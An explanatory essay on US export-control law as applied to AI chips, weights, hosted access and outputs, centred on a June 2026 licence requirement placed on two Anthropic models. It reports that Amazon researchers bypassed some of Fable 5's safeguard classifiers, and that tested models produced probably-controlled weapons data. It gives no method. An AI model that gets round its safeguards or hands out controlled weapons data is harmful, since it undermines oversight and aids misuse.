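# Export controls on access to AI models: exemptions for allies and the risk of leakage

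## How export controls work and what there is to control in an AI system

Export controls are laws that let a government forbid exports or require permission for them. The United States once applied them mainly to arms sales, extended them to commercial goods during the Second World War, and now also applies them to software and technical knowledge. In June 2026 it used them to bar foreign persons from accessing two AI models that stay on the servers of their American developer, Anthropic. Whether rules written for physical goods can restrict access to such models, and whether people in allied countries should be exempt, depends on what American law counts as an export and which part of an AI system the government wants to keep from foreign persons.

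### Licences, lists and end uses

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) divides American export law by department: the Treasury enforces economic sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department licenses "dual-use" items, which have civilian uses as well as military, terrorism, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement ones. Commercial AI falls mostly under Commerce. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the authority of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

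When an export requires a licence, the exporter may not go ahead until BIS approves the transaction, and BIS can refuse or attach conditions. Most trade needs no licence, even though BIS has very wide jurisdiction. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, the items "subject to the EAR" include everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign products made with American parts or technology. An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Published information and most published software are not subject to the EAR.

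To find out whether a licence is necessary, an exporter answers four main questions, which BIS's *Part 732* puts in this order: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what they will do with it. (The official text has a fifth, about what else the recipient does, aimed at people who finance or ship goods for weapons programmes.)

The exporter answers the first question by checking the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code called an export control classification number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips, for instance, have the code 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment; a D would mean software and an E would mean technology. Each entry also gives the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter looks up those reasons on the Country Chart, a grid of countries and reasons, where an X in the relevant cell means that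 the export needs a licence. For some items, the rules use country groups instead of the chart. The most important group for AI is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Items that no entry describes are classified as EAR99 and need a licence only in special cases.

Even where the chart shows an X, an exporter who meets the conditions of a licence exception can ship without applying to BIS first. Licence exceptions are standing permissions, and they are one of the legal forms that an exemption for allies can take.

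A separate set of rules, the end-use and end-user controls, governs who may receive an item and what they may use it for. These rules apply to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, and licence exceptions generally do not override them. They cover work on missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, certain military uses, and organisations that BIS has put on its Entity List for acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. A machine that other German firms could buy without a licence may therefore need one if the buyer is a German firm on the Entity List.

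BIS can also tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a specific transaction, in what exporters call an is-informed letter. A 2001 copy of the rules allowed this when there was "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to," a forbidden activity. Diversion means passing a lawfully exported item to a user or use that the licence rules forbid. Under the current rules, BIS can halt a shipment already on its way until the exporter gets a licence.

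### Exports that happen inside the country

A foreign engineer who learns how to build something in an American laboratory can take that knowledge home without shipping anything. BIS therefore treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. A foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee, and any entity not organised under US law. A company "releases" technology or source code when it lets a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals them, or when it passes them on in speech or writing. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as typical occasions.

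Suppose a camera maker in Ohio hires a Chinese citizen on a work visa, and a colleague tells him over lunch how the company builds its infrared cameras. Legally, the company may have exported infrared camera technology to China, even though nothing was sent abroad. New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* uses the same case to explain the idea. According to BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, the company needs a licence for the conversation only if it would need one to send the same technology to the employee's home country. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an old text that the bureau still hosts, justifies the rule on the grounds that there is "no more effective way of disclosing sensitive technical information" than working side by side.

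This system determines a person's nationality by legal status, so an Indian citizen who has become a permanent resident of the United Kingdom counts as British, even when he is working in the United States. The State Department's stricter rules for weapons treat a release as an export to every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency. An exemption for "allied nationals" would therefore cover different people depending on which test its drafters adopted.

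The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code (the form of a program that people write and read) but not object code (the compiled form that a machine executes). "Technology" is defined narrowly, roughly as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A foreign employee in Ohio who runs a finished program has not necessarily received technology or source code. Lawyers dispute whether someone who types questions into an AI model has received either.

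### Five things a government might control

A foreign customer can obtain American AI in several forms, and a government could require a licence for any of them. A software company in Lyon, for example, might buy AI chips, rent them, download a model's weights, call a model over the internet, or keep the answer it gets back.

**Chips.** If the company buys chips, the hardware crosses the border and belongs to the company. The sale ordinarily needs no licence today. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's account of the rules now in force, lists the destinations that need one as country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. France is not among them. The seller cannot practically recall the chips, but the EAR still apply to them in France. The company would therefore need a licence to resell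 them to a buyer in China, and reselling them without one would be diversion. The US government also keeps some control through software keys, the codes that let a customer use a product or renew the right to use it. BIS controls a key in the same way as the hardware it unlocks. If the Lyon company were later added to the Entity List, its supplier could need a licence to renew the key, although a chip that requires no key would keep working. Chips do favour the controller in one respect, because a company that resells a chip no longer has it.

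**Remote compute access.** The company could instead rent the same chips by the hour in a data centre in Virginia. Only data would then cross the Atlantic, with code and training material going to Virginia and results coming back. The data-centre owner keeps the hardware and can close the account at any time, but it cannot take back results that the company has downloaded, which may include the weights of a model trained on the rented chips. For a long time, rules about shipment did not fit rental well. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, which predates the present rules, described Chinese entities using cloud services to reach chips that they could not lawfully buy, and argued that BIS lacked a clear legal framework for dealing with this. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule to treat remote access to chips more like physical shipment (BIS, 2026).

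**Model weights.** Weights are the learned numbers that, combined with the model's code, make a working AI model. When the Lyon company downloads them, a file crosses the border and the company has its own complete copy, while the developer keeps the original. With enough computing power, the company can run its copy, alter it or pass it on without the developer knowing. A contract might oblige the company to delete the file, but nobody outside the company can check that it has deleted every copy. Developers who publish their weights give up control from the start. American Action Forum cites a Reuters report that Chinese institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army built a military intelligence tool on Llama, whose weights Meta had made public.

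Whether encrypted weights count as exported depends more on who can decrypt them than on where they are stored. Under BIS's rules, an American developer that stores unclassified technology or software on a server in Lyon has not exported it if strong end-to-end encryption protects the file and no third party has the means to decrypt it. This exclusion does not cover data deliberately stored in a D:5 country. If sending the weights to a foreign company would need a licence, the developer would need comparable permission to give that company the key, knowing it would use the key to decrypt them.

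In January 2025, BIS used the AI Diffusion Rule to add an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the rule did not cover open-weight models or closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told enforcement officials in May 2025 not to apply the rule. BIS removed the entry in November 2026, but it can still restrict exports of unpublished weights through end-use controls and is-informed letters.

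**Model access.** Most customers never receive the weights. The Lyon company sends a question through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program calls another, and the model processes it on the provider's servers and returns an answer. Of the five, access is the easiest to withdraw, because the provider can close the account at once. The provider can also refuse particular requests or log who asked for what. The law is least settled here, because the company and the provider exchange only questions and answers, and it is hard to point to a controlled item that anyone has shipped.

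**Model outputs.** A model's answers are text, code or images, and they cross the border each time the company uses the model. The company can keep them and forward them to anyone, even after the provider closes its account. Most answers would not concern export officials. A translated contract is not "technology" in the EAR's sense, but unpublished instructions for making a controlled sensor might well be. Outputs can also be used in bulk for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. With enough well-chosen answers, the Lyon company could build a model that reproduces some of the abilities of one whose weights it has never held, even after the provider ends its access.

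### Why the controls began with chips

The United States began by controlling hardware. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS has tried since October 2022 to limit the access of companies headquartered in China to the computing power they need to develop and deploy frontier AI. Chips suited the existing system because the control list can describe them by their performance and inspectors can count them. Software is harder to contain, especially when developers publish it, and Cremean thinks this is why agencies have imposed so few controls on it. Before controlling an emerging technology, officials must consider under ECRA how far other countries have developed it, how the control would affect American development, and whether it would actually limit the technology's spread abroad. Cremean expects most software controls to do little to limit that spread, and she thinks chip controls have only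 marginal, perhaps short-lived benefits.

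## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer that evening, and Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June. The requirement was the first export control to target specific AI models, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). The letter came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review system for new models.

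### The order of 2 June and the release of 9 June

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a review process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners.

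The same section contains a disclaimer that it is not intended to authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The disclaimer covers only that section, and the order elsewhere preserves the powers that departments already hold by law, including Commerce's power to require export licences. A developer who read the section in early June might well have concluded, though, that no licence requirement was coming.

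Anthropic released its two models a week later, well before the 60 days were up. Since April it had been sharing an earlier Mythos model through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic considered that model too dangerous for the general public because it could find unknown security flaws and combine them into working attacks.

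Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would probably still be some way from anything dangerous. The US government helped test these safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

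Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way round some of the safeguards, and Amazon reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) uses interviews with more than half a dozen people on various sides to reconstruct what happened next. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models worried him. On 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models.

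### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and it reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. The government did not publish it, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times, reports that Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

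HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists the transactions this covered. Anthropic needed a licence to send a model out of the United States, to send it from one foreign country to another, to transfer it within a foreign country, or to release it to a foreign person in the United States. The last requirement applied to Anthropic's own staff, so an engineer in its San Francisco office on a temporary work visa could no longer use the models without a licence. Green card holders kept their access, although some early reports wrongly said that only US citizens could.

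Lutnick made no exception for allies. A bank in London needed the same licence as a ministry in Beijing.

On paper, the order imposed a licence requirement, not a ban. Anthropic could apply for a licence through BIS's ordinary online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it. Violations carried civil and criminal penalties.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of ECRA and lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used that power before, according to Dawn. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence or be used for its purposes.

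The second provision concerns a short list of countries, including China and Russia, yet the letter applied to the whole world. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but says that nobody had used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country. One Anthropic customer has gone to court over a separate dispute about whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question.

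Reporters who saw the letter disagreed about how much Lutnick had explained. Bloomberg wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said he noted a risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both descriptions could be accurate if he stated the legal test but left out the facts behind it. That reading fits the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which is based on the published letter and finds no explanation of what military intelligence might do with the models.

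### Why Anthropic shut the models for everyone

Anthropic also cut off Americans, which Lutnick had not ordered, because the requirement took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Both models were offline by 10 p.m., and Anthropic's other models stayed up.

An online service may know a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these reveals citizenship, so the service cannot easily tell a Canadian working in Texas on a visa from an American living there. A single business account may serve thousands of employees whose passports only their employer has seen. This probably explains why Anthropic also withdrew Mythos 5, even though its few users all worked in organisations Anthropic had chosen. When Commerce later restored access to the model for a list of approved organisations, it also had to exempt their foreign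 employees from the requirement.

The deemed-export rule is easier to follow in a laboratory, where the employer knows who holds which visa. Anthropic had to apply it overnight to a product it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The rule was also a poor fit for the reported danger. Amazon had found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards that an American criminal could exploit as easily as a foreign spy. The letter had the effect of a recall only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. If it had been able to, it could lawfully have kept serving Fable 5 to every American without fixing the weakness.

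### The dispute over the danger

The Commerce Department at first declined to comment. The next day, David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the fullest early defence of the order in a post on X. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had reported a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), and that Amodei had refused either to fix it or to pull the model. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and hoped to lift the control once Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

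Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. He said the company had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon in need of regulation, then dismissed a way of unlocking one (New Kerala, 2026). The argument has some force, since Anthropic had warned that without safeguards Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage". The case for selling it to the public therefore depended on those safeguards working.

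Anthropic replied that Amazon's method had not unlocked the dangerous abilities. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the evening of the shutdown, that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later tested other models on the same material, and several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same.

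If those results are right, a foreign intelligence service would have gained little from this bypass. But the results are Anthropic's own, and the company had a lot of money at stake. A month after the order, Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, still found it unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic on how serious the flaw was, but almost all of it comes from Anthropic.

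More broadly, Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every leading company from releasing anything. It also objected to the procedure, saying that it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts.

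The later repair supports the government's case that Anthropic could have done more. Within about two weeks, the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refused harmless coding requests more often. What Sacks had asked for was therefore achievable, at least for this flaw. But press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan describe a stricter demand, for safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many security experts say no one knows how to build those.

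The two sides also disagree about what happened on 12 June. Sacks described a refusal by Anthropic. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that it had received no earlier sign that officials saw Fable 5 as a national security threat. The accounts are partly compatible. Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond and argued that the flaw was trivial, which officials may have taken as a refusal.

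Questioned at a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

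### Suspicions about China

In their reported explanations, officials cited a risk of diversion but did not accuse anyone of having passed either model to an adversary. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations with the company about the jailbreak and the export controls.

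The *Washington Post* then reported a more specific complaint. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later disclosed about 50 more. Officials believed one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Other outlets named it as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. Anthropic cut off the company's access when the government asked, before the June letter. The *Post* reported that the episode still damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

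Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* adds reasons for caution about this version. The *Post* relied on anonymous sources, and its owner, Jeff Bezos, is executive chairman of Amazon, whose report had set off the crisis. Even if accurate, the story describes an allied company that officials distrusted, and does not say that anyone in China used the model or learned anything from it through that company. The June order therefore shows that officials feared leakage, but provides no confirmed case of it.

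### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington for talks by 14 June. On 26 June, Commerce exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. (Mayer Brown says this letter came one week after the first, but the letters are dated two weeks apart.) On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

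Lutnick addressed the final letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick based the withdrawal on a new evaluation of the diversion risk and on commitments from the company. Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

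Anthropic announced four undertakings of its own on the same day, and these are more detailed:

- For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, along with staff to help test them.
- It will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint security research.
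- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard.

The first of these promises closely resembles the early access that the executive order had made voluntary for developers. Anthropic had already cooperated with government testers for nearly two years before June, but it was now making these promises to a department that could reimpose the licence requirement. The company was also still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, would get Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

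### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and control by letter

OpenAI also held back a model in the same weeks. On 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). In the announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes without naming the company, OpenAI said it had shown the government what the models could do and was limiting the first release at the government's request. It called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the coming weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that OpenAI considered the government's reviews unsustainable.

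Accounts of the GPT-5.6 release describe a request and mention no licence requirement. But OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose its two best models overnight. Kessler made the connection in July, when a congressman asked him how the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order.

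For officials, the main advantage of a letter is speed. BIS can impose a licence requirement at once, without publishing a draft rule and inviting comments. Kessler told the House that an is-informed letter, unlike a licence application, does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. If officials believed that a dangerous model was open to the public, months of rulemaking would have been too slow. Letters are also easy to withdraw, and a Commerce spokesman presented the department's quick response as a success.

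BIS had sent such letters before, mostly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. In June it used one to cut off a product worldwide, which made the method's weaknesses more serious. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so if Anthropic was right that other models could do what Fable 5 had done, those models stayed on sale. Because the letter was private, other developers could not learn from it what would lead BIS to treat them the same way.

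Four members of Congress, two from each party, raised these problems with Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). They asked whether only Anthropic's models had the worrying ability, whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard, and what would have to happen before it lifted the requirement. They also asked whether other developers had received such letters or soon would.

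Rasser objects most to how the case began. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, and Amazon's chief executive could take an unverified finding straight to a cabinet secretary. Rasser would have preferred a range of responses, so that a narrow jailbreak might lead only to a repair and closer monitoring. Instead, the outcome depended heavily on whether senior officials felt that Anthropic was cooperating. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that when Lutnick was asked in September whether he trusted Amodei, he said yes and explained, "They've done what we asked."

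## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Commerce withdrew the June order before any court ruled on whether the department had the power to issue it. That power depends on whether a company exports an AI model when it lets a foreign person use the model over the internet. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes Lutnick as applying laws about transfers of sensitive technology to mere use. Export rules assume that one party passes an identifiable item to another. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that when customers can call a model at any hour, it is hard to say whether that item is the weights, the computation behind each answer or the capability itself.

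Lutnick did not spell out his legal reasoning, but the order needs something like this argument:

1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are "technology" that the EAR cover.
2. Anthropic releases that technology to a user when the model answers a prompt.
3. A release to a foreign person is an export, or a deemed export if the person is in the United States.
4. Anthropic therefore needs a licence before it gives a foreign person access.

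The conclusion also depends on such exports needing a licence, a requirement the is-informed letter imposed. Most of the dispute is about whether answering a prompt releases anything.

### Whether a model is "technology"

The EAR cover commodities, software and technology. Technology is information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and a note in BIS's *Definitions of Terms* lists "models" among the forms it can take, between "diagrams" and "formulae". The word probably refers to engineering models, since Mayer Brown traces it back to at least 1996, long before anyone was selling access to an AI model.

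Weights fit the definition better, because anyone who wants to run Fable 5 needs them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export controls. BIS classified weights as technology under entry 4E091. By June 2026 it was no longer enforcing that entry, but the April 2026 version of its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* still contained a provision on foreign-made weights that relied on the entry.

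Lutnick did not use the entry, and his letter named the models rather than their weights. Mayer Brown says this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology. The distinction matters because Anthropic's customers use the model without receiving the weights, even though a model is little more than its weights and some code.

BIS applies a stricter test to technology it controls through its list. The list covers technology "required" for a listed item, according to the University of Washington's copy of the official *General Technology Note*. BIS defines "required" technology as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. In its example, a product needs a licence only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Three manufacturing techniques together let a factory reach 399 MHz, and two more take it past 400, so only those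 two are "required".

A general-purpose model would rarely pass this test. It might help an engineer design a controlled radar, but it also helps with unrelated work such as tax returns, and it is seldom the reason the radar exceeds the control threshold. Mayer Brown notes that the letter does not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 is necessary or required.

Lutnick avoided the stricter test by using an end-use control, which does not depend on the list. He still needed an item to control, and classifying the model as software would have caused a problem inside the United States, where the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The government's best position is therefore that the weights are technology, but it then has to show that customers receive them.

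### What counts as releasing it

BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) introduced the current definition of a release, which can happen through inspection or through speech or writing. BIS explained there that inspection counts only if it actually reveals technology. A visitor who briefly sees a machine has not necessarily learned how to build it. BIS added that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because by definition it does not reveal the technology.

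Some commenters on the draft asked BIS to add the word "actually" to the definition. BIS refused, saying its intent was already clear. The plainest statement of the limit is therefore in the bureau's explanation of the rule, not in the rule itself. This makes it easier for BIS to depart from the limit, though a court would still expect it to explain the change.

Someone who uses Fable 5 sends text and gets text back. Harvard Law Review stresses that the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, and calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release. Similarly, a hospital that sends blood samples to an outside laboratory benefits from the laboratory's equipment without learning how to make it.

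The 2016 explanation also covers theft. If someone hacks into a database and copies controlled technology, BIS regards the hacker, not the company that stored the technology, as the person who released it. This rule would apply to a foreign intelligence service that stole Fable 5's weights, but not to one that paid for a subscription, because the subscriber would not have taken any technology from the database.

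The argument also depends on where the user is. For a foreign person inside the United States, an export requires a release or other transfer of technology or source code. For a user in Toronto, the relevant words are "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", which also cover object code. Under that wording, something controlled has to leave the country, and Anthropic transmits only the answer to Toronto. BIS cannot easily combine the two tests, because in 2016 it rejected a suggestion to add "release" after "actual shipment", saying that release was a separate concept.

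### Three engineers

Suppose three French engineers are working in California on temporary visas, and all of them have some kind of access to Fable 5.

Suppose a French engineer at Anthropic opens the file that holds a model's weights. He would learn almost nothing from looking at billions of numbers, so it is not obvious that the file "reveals" anything to him. But he can now copy it and run the model elsewhere, and the deemed-export rule covers "otherwise transferring" technology as well as releasing it. According to Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release. Anthropic would then need a licence if BIS required one for sending the weights to France. An engineer who has permission to open the file but never does has had only potential access.

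Another user asks Fable 5 for a poem about the sea. The poem is not needed to develop, produce or use an item, so it is not technology, and BIS places information that is not technology outside the EAR. The model's weights have not moved either, so it is hard to identify an export.

The third asks for help with a missile guidance system, and the model writes detailed, accurate instructions that nobody has published. The government may well control what she has received, probably under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). CustomsMobile's *Release* reproduces the ITAR definition, under which a written exchange of technical data with a foreign person is a release. The EAR do not cover items that the State Department controls exclusively, but Commerce controls some missile-related technology with civilian uses, so the EAR might apply instead. Either way, the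 controlled item is the set of instructions, not Fable 5.

Lutnick's letter required a licence for all three.

### Cloud software and the old advisory opinions

Companies had good reason to think that BIS did not regulate hosted software. According to Mayer Brown, BIS consistently held that remote access to cloud software is not an export unless the provider also transfers technology or source code. The firm cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The industry has relied on them widely, and they were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

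The 2016 rule supports the same conclusion. In response to two commenters, BIS wrote that the EAR "do not control services as such", apart from two provisions. One restricted what Americans could do to help foreign missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The other prohibited, among other things, servicing an item involved in a violation of the rules. Otherwise, an exporter only had to determine whether it was sending someone a commodity, software or technology.

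These statements do not bind BIS forever. Under the EAR, nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is "subject to the EAR", so the opinions have limited formal weight. The government could also say that the opinions dealt with ordinary business software. For a spy who wants to find flaws in a bank's network, using Mythos 5 may be nearly as good as owning it, which is not true of a hosted spreadsheet. That is a serious reason to regulate access, and the government might want a new power to do so, but it does not show that the existing definition of release already provides that power.

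Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January 2026 that would extend export controls to remote access. They reason that Congress would not need to grant BIS this power if BIS already had it. This is fair but limited evidence, because legislators sometimes vote for a bill to remove doubt, and only one chamber had passed this one.

The rule on software keys supports the government's case better than the definition of release does. BIS controls these keys in the same way as the products they unlock, and says they "allow users the ability to use" software or hardware. An API key does roughly that, so the government could argue that Anthropic needs the same permission to send a key to a customer in Toronto as it would to send the model.

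The wording could be read to cover API keys, but the rest of the provision suggests that BIS had installed products in mind. It addresses cases where a company exports software or hardware together with "the associated software key" and the customer later needs a renewal. Anthropic's customers have no copy of the model for a key to unlock. If API keys counted, BIS would have reversed its position on cloud software without saying so.

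Commerce had a narrower option that did not require an export. The provision on the activities of Americans now covers certain support for foreign military intelligence as well as for weapons programmes. BIS could perhaps have used it to stop Anthropic from serving a Chinese military intelligence agency, even if only answers left Anthropic's servers, but could not have used it to cut off a bank in London.

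### Whether Fable 5 was already published

According to the Harvard Law Review, the EAR's exclusion of published software gives Anthropic a plausible defence. Software counts as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". One example in the rules is a subscription open to anyone who wants to buy the information.

Subscribers to Anthropic's Fable 5 could use the model but could not copy its weights or pass them on, so Anthropic had not published Fable 5 in the ordinary sense. The exception for published technology is most useful as a reply to the government's own theory that Anthropic hands over its technology each time the model answers. On that theory, Anthropic had been handing the technology to the general public since 9 June, which begins to look like publication. Anthropic does not need the exception if the model's answers hand over no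 technology.

The government could answer that Anthropic restricted what customers did with the service, so even on this theory the technology was never free of restrictions. The defence also does not help with Mythos 5, which only a few selected organisations could use.

### Distillation as a kind of release

Harvard Law Review predicts that Commerce will argue that access to a model is equivalent to its release, because a foreign laboratory can use the model's answers to reproduce its abilities, a process called distillation. Anthropic would find this argument awkward to dismiss because it has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign developers distilled its models.

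The essay replies by comparing a model's answers to object code. A skilled engineer can, with slow and difficult work, turn object code back into something like the original source code, but BIS excludes object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of laborious extraction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make a model's answer a release.

This comparison works well for foreign persons inside the United States. It is less convincing for people abroad, because sending object code to another country is an export. It also requires extending an exclusion that BIS wrote into its rules to a practice that the rules do not mention.

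A better objection is that distillation takes a very large number of answers. Even a laboratory that collects enough of them has to train new weights and never obtains the original ones. A lawyer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to check a contract is not distilling the model. Concern about distillation would justify rules against collecting answers in bulk, or requiring providers to watch for it, but it does not make each answer a release of the model. It is also uncertain whether distillation had anything to do with the June order. Hoefer notes that the report of such a worry came from a single source.

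### When the answer is the controlled item

The government could instead argue that users receive controlled technology in the model's answers, rather than the model itself. This avoids the problem of release, since Anthropic sends each answer to the person who asked for it. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer could be information necessary to develop or use something the EAR already cover, such as software for conducting cyberattacks.

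Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the fullest case for this theory. It argues that existing law clearly covers AI outputs. A missile schematic generated by a model is just as dangerous as one in a leaked document, and the State Department and Commerce both define controlled information by its content, regardless of whether a person wrote it.

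The Law Reform Institute tested whether AI models can produce controlled technical data. It worked with an expert who had analysed for the State Department whether items fell under the ITAR, and asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of weapons. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably be controlled. The testers asked directly, without jailbreaks. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate, so the results don't show how much the answers would help a weapons designer.

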